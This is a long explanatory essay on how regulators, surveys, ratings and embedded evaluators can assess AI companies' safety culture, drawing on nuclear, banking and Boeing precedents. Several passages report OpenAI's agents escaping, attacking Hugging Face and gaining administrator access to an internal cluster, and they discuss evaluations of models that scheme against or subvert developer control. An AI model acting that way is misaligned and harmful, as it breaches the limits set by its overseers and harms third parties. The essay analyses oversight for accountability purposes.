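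Some leavers have also had reasons to keep quiet. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice and said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Kokotajlo has said that he refused to sign even though he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. His willingness to take that risk is strong evidence that he believed his own warnings. The risk is also a reason to suspect that other leavers signed and said nothing.

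Employees who stay have salaries and friendships to protect, and some have visas that depend on the job. SB 53's whistleblower rules cover only some employees. Anonymity makes it safer to talk, and journalists at outlets such as WIRED have interviewed OpenAI employees who would not give their names. But readers can't judge an unnamed source's position or motives, so they have to trust that the journalist has. Curi's unnamed sources in Washington disagree about OpenAI. One, close to the administration, said that researchers had "neutered" the company, while a White House official called it an incredible partner.

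Anonymous interviews also leave out most of the staff. Suppose a reporter contacts 200 employees, 20 agree to talk, and 15 of those say that people are afraid to raise concerns. That is 75% of those interviewed, but the share of all 200 who think so could be anywhere from 7.5%, if the other 180 are content and simply busy, to 97.5%, if they are all too frightened to reply. The interviews alone cannot narrow that range, because both contented and frightened employees might not reply. The reporter could help by saying how many people she contacted and which teams they worked on, and by asking for documents.

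### If the worried staff leave

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who helped write the safety chapter of the EU code, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If many people followed that advice, they would change the companies' culture and what outsiders could learn about it.

In the invented team, eight of the 16 people who stayed thought the company careless. If those eight left too, only satisfied employees would remain, and a visitor who interviewed them all would hear no complaints. Yet the culture might well be worse, because the people most likely to object to a rushed test would have gone. Outsiders would also lose witnesses with current knowledge. People who leave can usually speak more freely, but what they know soon goes out of date, and once the company has released two more models, they may be able to say little about how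 it tested them.

The case for leaving is that worried staff who stay help build the systems they fear, and the company can point to them as proof that it takes safety seriously. Researchers are also scarce, and an OpenAI investor told Axios that AI chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep the best ones. But staff can threaten to leave only while they still work there, and a few departures that prompt a company to change might achieve more than a mass exodus. The choice depends largely on whether the people who stay can influence decisions. Brockman's cancelled donation suggests that they sometimes can, though the dismissals suggest there are limits to what OpenAI will accept.

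A mass departure would leave outsiders with worse evidence overall. They would get a lot of detailed testimony in the first few months, but after that they would hear mostly from people who had seen no reason to leave.

### Why criticism counts for more than praise

Outsiders learn little when employees praise their company's culture, because the company pays them and frightened employees may praise it as well as contented ones. A detailed account of a manager punishing someone for giving a warning is much rarer and easier to check. Suppose that in a given year, investigators confirm such an account at 20 of every 100 companies with a bad culture and 2 of every 100 with a good one. An outsider who initially thinks a company is equally likely to have either culture would lower the estimated chance of a good one from 50% to 9% (2 out of 22) after a confirmed account, but raise it only to 55%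 (98 out of 178) after a year without one.

The numbers are invented, but the imbalance should hold wherever confirmed accounts are rare and come mostly from badly run companies. A company that asks for trust because of its culture is making a claim about thousands of people, most of whom will never speak in public. A few well-documented problems can seriously weaken that claim, even though praise from hundreds of happy employees isn't enough to establish it.

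Employees' criticism can be wrong. Any large company has some unhappy staff, and one confirmed case of retaliation disproves the claim that nobody suffers for speaking up, but it doesn't show that most people are afraid. Sam (2026), in *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, notes that cynics regard the companies' admissions about escaped AI agents as publicity stunts. Like the charge of "doom marketing", this suspicion is weak when the complaint is about carelessness, because a company gains nothing when a former employee tells NPR that its culture is broken.

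Praise is more believable when it comes from someone with a grievance. Robinson described his former colleagues as conscientious, and the dismissed researchers wrote that OpenAI used to encourage open disagreement. These compliments are probably better evidence than anything on the company's recruitment page. But Robinson did not think such praise justified lighter rules. Marshall reports that Robinson wants governments to regulate advanced AI much as they regulate nuclear power and aviation.

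## Can surveys and inspections measure safety culture?

People in nuclear power and aviation, the two industries Robinson wants governments to copy, have spent decades trying to measure safety culture, and bank supervisors started more recently. If their methods work, they could make an AI company's culture legible, meaning that an outsider could read it, compare it with other companies' cultures and check it. Staff surveys do measure something real, but researchers have mostly tested them where nobody's licence depended on the answers.

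### Surveys at 63 nuclear sites

In the summer of 2010, workers at nearly every American nuclear power site received an online survey about safety. *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared the workers' answers with how well each site ran. Two of its three researchers worked for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, and the third worked for the industry's own safety institute.

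The researchers invited about 100 randomly chosen people at each of 63 sites, or 6,333 people in all. Just under half responded, which gave 2,876 usable sets of answers, or about 46 per site. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals" on a scale from 1 to 7. The average score was 5.61.

The researchers then compared each site's average with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and −1 would mean that problems fell in perfect step as culture scores rose. These are some of the results:

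| Measure of performance | Correlation with culture score, 2010 | Correlation, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Concerns that people took to the NRC | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Inspection findings that inspectors linked to culture | −0.39 | −0.20 (not significant) |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Rate of human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
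| Injuries that kept staff from their normal work | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

Of the 22 correlations, 21 were in the expected direction and 13 were statistically significant. If the survey had measured nothing useful, about one would have been significant by chance.

A correlation of −0.37 is still modest. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 62% of the sites in the lower half for culture would also be in the worse half for shutdowns, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. An inspector who used the scores to decide which sites to visit would do better than if she chose at random. But if she closed plants because of low scores, many of her decisions would be wrong.

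The study also can't show that good culture caused good performance. Staff at a plant that keeps shutting down may lose faith in their managers and rate them lower, so poor performance could be causing the low scores. The scores predicted some of the next year's problems, but only three of the 11 measures had a significant link with the overall score in both years. Morrow and colleagues add that no established score separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one.

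The survey's least useful questions were those about staff themselves. Staff agreed almost unanimously with statements such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", averaging 6.54 out of 7, but their answers had little connection with how most sites performed. They rated management's commitment to safety lower, at 5.07, and those ratings tracked performance much better. Surveys therefore seem to work best when they ask staff what they see other people do. A regulator would learn almost nothing if everyone at an AI company strongly agreed that they personally worry about AI risk.

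Some surveys fail altogether. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, from Brookhaven National Laboratory, describes a scale that was designed to measure safety culture at a nuclear plant but did not distinguish between groups of staff who should have differed.

### What the nuclear regulator does with culture

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not require plants to have a good safety culture as a condition of operating, but in June 2011 it issued a policy statement encouraging plant owners to have one. Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, mocked the commission for declaring something important to public health and then not requiring it. An earlier review for the NRC helps explain the commission's caution. It found that the regulator's role in promoting safety culture was unclear and that researchers still had to identify reliable ways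 to measure it.

Instead of grading culture directly, NRC inspectors work backwards from faults. Morrow and colleagues describe the system as it stood in 2010 and 2011:

1. An inspector finds a fault. For example, a worker did maintenance without an approved work order.
2. The inspector decides what contributed most to it. If the cause looks like a wider habit, such as careless planning of work, she labels the finding accordingly.
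3. If four or more findings within 12 months have the same label, the NRC treats them as a possible pattern.
4. If it also doubts that the plant is doing enough about the pattern, it formally records a problem that cuts across the plant's work.

An inspector could use the same method at an AI company. In one year she might find that staff tested the wrong version of a model, released another before an outside team had attacked its filter, and twice cut a trial short. If she traced all four faults to launch deadlines, she would have better evidence about the culture than a chief executive's speech, because to rebut it the company would have to dispute four separate sets of records.

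But this method finds a bad culture only after it has caused faults, which may be too late if the first serious fault is a disaster. It also needs inspectors who visit regularly, and SB 53 does not provide for any.

Fear of raising concerns is particularly hard to find this way. The NRC had a separate category for whether staff felt free to raise concerns, but it had no formal problem on record in that category for any site at the end of 2010 or 2011. Yet in 2010 it received 66 allegations from staff and contractors at one site, when the average was six. People may have felt free to complain to the NRC but not to their managers, or the complaints may have had nothing to do with fear.

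### Dutch supervisors in the boardroom

The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), studies culture more directly. According to its book *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, the 2008 financial crisis showed that supervising "figures and facts" was not enough. DNB's *Methods for supervising behaviour and culture* describes the first 30 or so studies, which began in May 2011 and covered banks, insurers and pension funds. By 2015 the total was about 50, and DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* draws on later examinations at 19 banks. Supervisors began most of these investigations because something had already worried them.

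An examination typically combines several kinds of evidence:

1. Supervisors, some of them trained in psychology, read documents such as board minutes.
2. They send a questionnaire to directors and managers.
3. They interview people separately about how the group makes decisions.
4. They sit in on a board meeting and watch who speaks first, who interrupts, and what happens when somebody disagrees.
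5. They compare all this, discuss their findings with the board, and later check whether it has changed anything.

Suppose eight of a bank's nine directors say in a questionnaire that they welcome challenge, but three of them admit in interviews that the chief executive dislikes bad news. At a board meeting with an observer present, he gives his opinion of a large loan first, and nobody questions it. Each piece of evidence is weak on its own, since the directors may have agreed about the loan, but taken together the evidence casts doubt on the questionnaire answers. Directors who know they are being watched can be polite for one meeting, but they would find it harder to fake a convincing argument about a loan.

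*De Nederlandsche Bank*, an account by Britain's Financial Reporting Council, says that the Dutch central bank focuses heavily on boards and senior managers and spends less time on how culture develops further down. The bank often found a tendency towards "consensus and optimism" at the top. At an AI company, this approach might show how executives decide on a launch, but it could easily miss a tester who had only two days to run tests.

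Other supervisors assess culture from a distance. Global Relay's *How bank supervisors can better address behavior and culture* mentions surveys across the British financial industry and self-assessments that Australia's regulator has required. These methods cost less and make it easier to compare many firms, but a self-assessment relies on the firm to describe its own faults.

There is little evidence that the Dutch approach makes banks safer. De Nederlandsche Bank (2023) concluded that much had improved over a decade but that directors should spend more time on reflection. It was judging its own programme and had no comparison group of similar banks outside the programme. It had also mostly chosen banks that already worried it, and some would probably have improved anyway.

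Even Steven Maijoor, the central bank's head of supervision, says in Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision* that he is "a little bit careful to focus too much on the culture part". He sees a strong link between governance and culture, but he cares most about how people behave, which governance affects. A supervisor who focused on governance would be back to examining formal matters like who reports to whom.

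### Boeing on paper and in interviews

After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to appoint experts to review Boeing's safety culture. They worked from March 2023 to February 2024. The FAA's *Expert Panel Review Report* lists their evidence: more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, seven existing surveys by the company and two unions, and over 250 interviews, each at least an hour long. The interviewees ranged from production workers to senior executives and a director, and also included FAA staff.

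Boeing's written procedures matched the international and American frameworks for managing safety, but in interviews the experts found a "disconnect" between senior management and everyone else. Many employees could not explain the company's safety culture programme or its purpose. The documents also changed constantly, and Boeing described one revision of its main safety manual only as "Major Rewrite".

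Boeing had also set up an online channel called Speak Up in 2019 so that staff could report concerns confidentially. Employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. The experts could not verify that managers systematically recorded and resolved these concerns. Some staff hesitated to report anything because managers who decided on pay and promotions might also have to investigate complaints from their own part of the company.

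Boeing could easily have met some of its own measures of progress without changing anything. It counted how many employees completed safety training but did not measure what they learned. Executives had to complete the training as part of their long-term incentive plan. Product safety accounted for only about 4% of the award in the 2022 annual bonus formula.

The interviews were useful, because an outsider who read only Boeing's procedures might have rated its safety culture as good. But the experts relied partly on whether staff recognised terms such as "Just Culture", which means treating honest mistakes fairly. A mechanic who has never heard the phrase may still report every loose bolt. The experts also found that some employees could describe daily habits that fitted the idea.

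They also studied only one company, so we can't tell from their report whether Airbus employees would have done better. The Alaska Airlines accident happened during their review, and they acknowledged that quality problems that became public in that period had increased their concern. Their report therefore can't show that interviews alone would have predicted the accident.

Boeing had some influence over what the experts heard. Its lawyers briefed some employees before the interviews, and some experts thought employees saw the exercise as an audit. Non-disclosure agreements kept proprietary information out of the report, so readers can't check much of the evidence for themselves.

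The experts recommended regular culture surveys and outside assessors. They also wanted Boeing to record every concern staff raised informally with a manager and track what happened to it. A statement from the Senate Commerce Committee went further and called for a safety management system "with teeth". Like the inquiry into the Nimrod, this investigation found a weak culture and prompted calls for better formal controls.

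### Values on the website and values at work

Companies other than Boeing also have a gap between what they say about themselves and what their staff see. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013; published in a finance journal in 2015) measured both across hundreds of American companies.

Guiso and colleagues first read the websites of all the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Of these, 85% had a section on corporate culture, and about 70% advertised integrity or a related value. Advertising integrity had no detectable link with profitability, stock market valuation or how often people brought class actions against the company. It was linked to higher customer satisfaction, perhaps because companies write these pages partly for customers. In an earlier version of the paper, they also found that advertised values were unrelated to the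 values of employees and even of managers.

They then used surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers. Random samples of staff at 679 companies had rated statements such as "Management's actions match its words" from 1 to 5. About 60% of those invited replied, and they sent their answers directly to the institute.

Companies whose staff rated management higher for integrity also tended to do better financially. An integrity score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 0.19 standard deviation increase in Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average company and one that scores above 84% of the others.

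The researchers worried that contented staff might agree with every favourable statement, which is known as the halo effect. They therefore adjusted for each company's answers to "This is a physically safe place to work", which should reflect general contentment but have little to do with managers' honesty. When they used "I can be myself around here" instead, the link with Tobin's q rose from 0.19 to 0.47. The link with profitability was significant only when they used this second statement. Staff opinion therefore seems to contain real information, but the strength of these links depends a good deal on how researchers correct for the halo effect.

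This study measured commercial success, and a profitable company can be dangerous. The companies had also volunteered for the ranking, and the study could not prove that integrity caused success. Even so, the results suggest that mission statements tell a regulator little about culture, while staff surveys may be somewhat useful.

Guiso and colleagues also found that integrity scores were 0.21 standard deviations lower at publicly traded companies than at similar private ones. Companies that had received venture capital did not show the same gap, so the finding may not apply to AI companies with such funding that plan to sell shares to the public.

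### Why AI companies are harder to measure

Researchers would struggle to repeat the nuclear study with AI companies because there are so few of them. A correlation of about 0.25 was enough for statistical significance with 63 sites, but it would have to reach about 0.67 with nine companies. The strongest correlation in the nuclear study was 0.48, so a culture survey could be as informative in AI as it was in nuclear power and still not produce a statistically significant result.

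They would also need an agreed measure of failure. Reactor shutdowns are frequent enough to count, and every plant reports them in a similar way. AI companies have no comparable shared record of escaped agents, abandoned tests or failed safeguards. As with internal reports, a low count might only mean that a company had noticed few of its failures.

Survey scores from small teams are unstable. If seven of the eight people who test a model for biological risks say they can stop a bad launch, the score is 88%. If one of the seven changes her mind, it drops to 75%. Interviews are also harder to use with small teams. The Financial Reporting Council's *Leeds Building Society* describes how the British lender's auditors could mostly use standard methods to test processes and incentives, but held confidential interviews and focus groups with about 200 staff, or 15% of the total, to find out what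 people believed. In an eight-person team, 15% is about one person, so assessors would have to talk to everyone, which would leave little anonymity.

The results would also go out of date quickly, because an AI company can replace its main model and hire hundreds of people between annual surveys. A nuclear plant, by contrast, may run the same reactor with many of the same people for decades.

Finally, staff at AI companies know which answers sound right. Many Boeing employees did not recognise the language of safety culture, but at a company whose founders often talk about catastrophe, nearly everyone could explain the dangers of AI, and some have written papers on them. An assessor would therefore learn very little by testing whether staff understood the company's safety message.

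Surveys, like employees' testimony, are more useful when they cover particular events rather than general opinions. One useful question would be "In the past three months, did a launch date shorten a test you worked on?" An assessor could also compare answers within one company. Suppose 95% of executives say that testers have enough time, but only 40% of testers agree. That gap would need explaining even without data from other AI companies. This kind of evidence was the most useful at Boeing.

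### When a licence depends on the answers

A survey that works as research may stop working once a regulator uses it to grant licences. Suppose that 85% of staff at a careful AI company, and 50% at a careless one, would honestly agree that people can raise concerns without fear. The survey easily distinguishes the two companies. A regulator then announces that a company needs a score of 80% to release its next model.

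Many of the staff own shares, which would fall in value if the company failed. Staff who know this have a reason to tick "agree" even if nobody orders them to lie. Suppose 70% of those who would have disagreed now tick "agree". The careful company's score rises from 85% to 95.5%, and the careless one's rises from 50% to 85%. Both companies get their licence, and the gap between them shrinks from 35 points to 10.5.

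Managers can raise the score without asking anyone to answer falsely. They can hold the survey just after bonuses arrive, leave out contractors, or give a talk beforehand about how well the company listens. The score also rises if critics have already left. Inflated scores hurt the company too, because its chief executive can no longer trust the survey to show whether people are frightened.

Some employees might instead cheat to lower the score. A researcher who thinks AI is advancing too fast could give a careful company terrible marks to try to delay its next model. This motive is plausible, since more than 1,100 employees asked for tools to slow automated AI development. In a team of eight, two such people could lower the score by 25 points.

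A survey probably degrades more when more depends on its results. If only 20% of dissatisfied staff changed their answers, the two invented companies would score 88% and 60%, and the survey would still distinguish them clearly. Guiso and colleagues found useful information in the Great Place to Work surveys, even though the answers helped decide which companies made a published list of the best employers. But a place on that list matters far less to a company than permission to release a model.

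A regulator could keep the stakes low by using bad scores only to decide which companies to inspect first. It could also have an outside body choose the questions, the date and who is surveyed, and keep individual answers from the company. The EU code's example of an anonymous survey leaves most of those choices to the company, but the company doesn't need a particular score to sell a model.

The American nuclear method is harder to manipulate than a survey, because inspectors look for cultural causes in faults they have already established. A company can raise its survey score by encouraging cheerful answers, but to reduce the number of faults it has to work more carefully or hide them, and hiding them may be a crime. Inspectors still use judgement when they decide that a fault reflects culture, and a company's lawyers would certainly dispute those decisions.

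### How outside ratings score AI companies' culture

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known outside rating of AI companies' safety practices. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July edition, seven experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators. One indicator, "reporting culture", covers whether employees feel they can safely report concerns about AI. The index does not survey staff, so the experts assess this by looking at how leaders behave, what third parties have found, and past incidents.

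The index gives no separate grade for culture. It combines that indicator with evidence about companies' legal structures and whistleblowing policies, and each expert decides how to weight them. Anthropic got a B for governance and accountability as a whole, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. A reader can't tell whether Anthropic did better than OpenAI because its staff speak more freely or because the experts preferred its legal structure.

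Most of the evidence is public. The institute also sent each company 35 questions, many of them about whistleblowing policies, and five of the nine replied. Because the answers come from the companies, they are closer to a corporate website than to the staff surveys that Guiso and colleagues found useful. The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also accepts that its focus on practices it can document may undervalue safety culture. The 2025 assessment that gave NVIDIA the top mark for risk culture used even less evidence, because it relied on published frameworks.

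Public evidence can still expose a gap between policy and practice. The index says that Meta's whistleblowing policy is of reasonable quality, but that the company undermined it by enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising Meta. This detail is more useful than a letter grade because Meta can dispute it and readers can look it up.

Low grades are harder to interpret when a company discloses little. The institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at DeepSeek or Z.ai, and it notes that China has no regulatory framework for protecting whistleblowers on AI safety. Like an empty reporting log, the lack of a clear channel could mean that staff are afraid to speak or that they raise concerns in other ways.

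Companies can also improve their ratings without changing how people work. Publishing a whistleblowing policy counts in a company's favour, and one indicator is whether the company answered the institute's own questions. Experts who admire a company's research may also read its policies more generously. Anthropic led five of the index's six categories, which might reflect better practices, a better reputation or both.

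The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. Over the next four months, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company fired three safety researchers, and Robinson resigned over its culture. The next edition can take these events into account only because they became public.

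## What can evaluators placed inside a company see?

The experts who grade companies for the AI Safety Index must rely mostly on public information. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access similar to an employee's, may learn of a problem while staff are still arguing about it. She can also compare what the company writes with what its people do.

In the invented release file, the head of safety signed a form on 28 June listing the documents he had read. A later reader of the file can check that the list is complete. An evaluator who had worked on the same floor since May might know things that would not be in the file. She might know that the form reached him at ten to six, with a message asking him to sign before dinner. She might also have noticed that the tester who objected on 14 May stopped getting invitations to planning meetings.

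Earlier outside reviews of AI companies relied mostly on documents and on the companies' own answers. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk in 2025, it asked the company to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions METR's assessment would depend on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on answers to more than two dozen questions about Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's August report. Reviews like these can find flaws in an argument, but a reviewer who reads that monitoring covers every use of a model inside the company can only believe it or ask the company again.

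Outsiders who test a finished model just before its release miss even more. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that the problem behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so such tests could not have caught it. Apollo adds that a model's danger often depends partly on the company's procedures, controls and norms, and "norms" is close to what this debate calls culture.

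### Six days at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face led to the first well-known test of inside access. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes how the news emerged. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, contacted it to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were responsible, and OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July. It gave a talk about the attack at a security conference on 5 August and published a 37-page report on 26 August.

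OpenAI was fairly quick to admit its role once it knew. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that nobody required the company to publish so much detail. But because disclosure was voluntary, OpenAI could choose what to leave out. Forlini found that OpenAI's report omitted the prompt its researchers had given the agents and contained no code, whereas Hugging Face's report included specific lines of code and evidence from its systems.

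OpenAI also let outsiders in. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names the security company CrowdStrike, which helped to validate key findings, as well as METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI's premises for six days, and they published their own 91-page report on the same day as the company's. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about the terms:

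- **Time:** OpenAI first offered two days at the end of July. It invited the investigators back twice in August after they had raised problems with the data.
- **Questions:** The two sides agreed on seven, all about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to what they did.
- **Dates:** OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July.
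- **Exclusions:** The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, or how well the company investigated and planned to fix it.
- **Redaction:** OpenAI could remove any non-public information. The investigators could describe the general terms of their work and state whether they thought important information was missing.
- **Money:** METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits.

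Critics have objected most to the dates and exclusions. Platformer reports that agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, between 13 and 19 July. METR had no mandate to examine this, and OpenAI's report covers it only briefly. The company under investigation had therefore set limits that excluded important events. OpenAI had a reason for choosing 13 July, since the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day, but an independent investigator could have continued past that date.

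The choice of questions was a bigger limitation for anyone interested in culture. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The investigators could have asked who received early warnings, whether anyone wanted to stop the test, and what happened to that person's message. None of the seven questions required them to, and OpenAI's monitoring was outside their remit. Their report is good evidence about the agents, but it cannot support or refute the allegation about the staff.

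The redactions seem to have done less damage. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted over 100 passages of the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They said that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and readers can't compare the drafts.

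METR wrote in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It said this had affected "judgment calls" in drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but it means that even an evaluator that takes no money from a company can feel pressure from it.

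OpenAI's decision to invite the investigators back counts in its favour, because a company that only wanted a favourable headline could have stopped after two days. METR says the extra visits substantially deepened its understanding. The inquiry also corrected the common belief that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. Outsiders would probably not have learned this from OpenAI's first statements.

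### Six desks at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun work. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would show the evidence to evaluators and let them report their conclusions.

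Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the six employees publish. This was an improvement, because the older terms, under which Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August Risk Report, let Anthropic block publication altogether.

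Yet Anthropic removed nothing from that earlier review and a great deal from the first report under the new arrangement. That report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

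That reason is plausible, because details of how Anthropic uses AI to build AI would be valuable to competitors. The contrast between the two reports also makes sense, because reviewers who have read only one document know few secrets, so the company has little to redact. Evaluators who work inside the company learn more, but they may not be able to show readers much of it.

Readers of the November report therefore have to trust METR's reasoning, whereas they would once have had to trust Anthropic's. A shareholder similarly relies on an auditor's opinion without seeing the invoices behind it, but she can also rely on laws about who may act as an auditor and on a regulator that punishes bad ones. METR's readers have only its reputation and its description of what Anthropic removed. That description is still useful, since METR could disclose whether its findings depended on redacted evidence,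 and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman made a similar promise in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The terms of these agreements differ from one another and from METR's terms at Anthropic.

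| Evaluator | Access | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | Risk assessments, including one of how far AI speeds up research | No veto; Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training records and staff | Whether models work against their developers, and whether anyone could detect it | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
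| METR at OpenAI | Records and versions of the model from one training run | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and error; a test of its monitoring is also planned | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models and selected tests | How well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally; OpenAI can request other redactions |
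| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers who analyse the inside of models | Monitoring and correcting training runs | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

OpenAI can also ask the assessors to delay publication. Some delay is reasonable if a report describes a weakness that critical systems still have, but a long delay could make the report useless, because the company may have replaced the model by then.

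*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce accepts no payment and can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete report, including the parts the public can't read. So a director could learn that a model used only inside OpenAI had failed a test, and would have to decide how to respond.

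Outside researchers were disappointed. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements did not meet Altman's promise. He noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to keep its commitments under the White House accord, which asks only for an outside auditor or evaluator.

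That judgement seems fair. OpenAI did more than any law required, but less than its chief executive had said it would two months earlier.

### Nobody's job is to examine culture

All four agreements at OpenAI concern models, tests or monitoring. Apollo argued in September that norms matter, but the four claims it will check are about whether models subvert their developers' control and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to culture. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the September pledge, in which Amodei wanted evaluators to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" and report incidents. Evaluators with that job could compare a promise with what staff did, but the pledge does not cover whether staff feel able to object.

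Evaluators who share an office with staff for months may learn about a company's safety culture informally, because they hear complaints, notice who speaks in meetings and see whether a manager welcomes bad news. But they also need to be present when safety work comes under pressure. Suppose a launch date puts serious pressure on a safety test about twice a year, at unpredictable times. Evaluators who visit for six days would have about a 3% chance of being there when it happens. The chance would rise to about 21% over six weeks, 49% over four months and 86% over a year.

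The lack of access to Slack matters partly because old messages could make up for a short visit. An evaluator who arrived in December could search for what staff wrote during the July attack, when they weren't writing with an evaluator in mind. Without those messages, she has to rely on what people remember and are willing to tell her.

OpenAI places conditions on Apollo's conversations with its staff. NPR reports that if an employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive discussion. OpenAI says assessors can also ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance. Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

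The rule is sensible for technical facts, because an engineer might misremember how a filter works, and a formal statement gives outsiders something they can hold the company to. It works badly for evidence about culture. Suppose a tester tells Apollo that her manager discouraged her from writing down an objection. OpenAI could hardly confirm this without identifying her, and there may be no document to prove it. She would also know that OpenAI had recently dismissed a researcher, who said the reason was how he communicated with METR.

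As a condition of its pilot, Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Outsiders may learn more about culture from Transluce's account of its access than from the pilot's formal subject. A company that grants awkward requests quickly shows some openness to challenge, and a regulator can ask about a list of refusals. Still, a company could have good security reasons to refuse, so the list would need explanations.

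### What a full audit would cover

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper that borrowed the scale running from "pathological" to "generative" cultures, proposes a much wider job for evaluators. Independent auditors would check what the leading AI companies claim about safety and security, and judge their practices against the law, their own policies and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole organisation, because a company can use a good model carelessly or do harm with one it never releases.

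The paper says auditors should assess governance and safety culture periodically and in depth. Their evidence would include governance records, staff interviews, the insides of models, training processes, and figures on how the company divides its computing power. Those figures would let auditors check complaints like Jan Leike's that his team was short of computing power.

Because audits differ in how much they can prove, the paper sorts them into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

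- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors depend heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a starting point for all developers of the most advanced AI.
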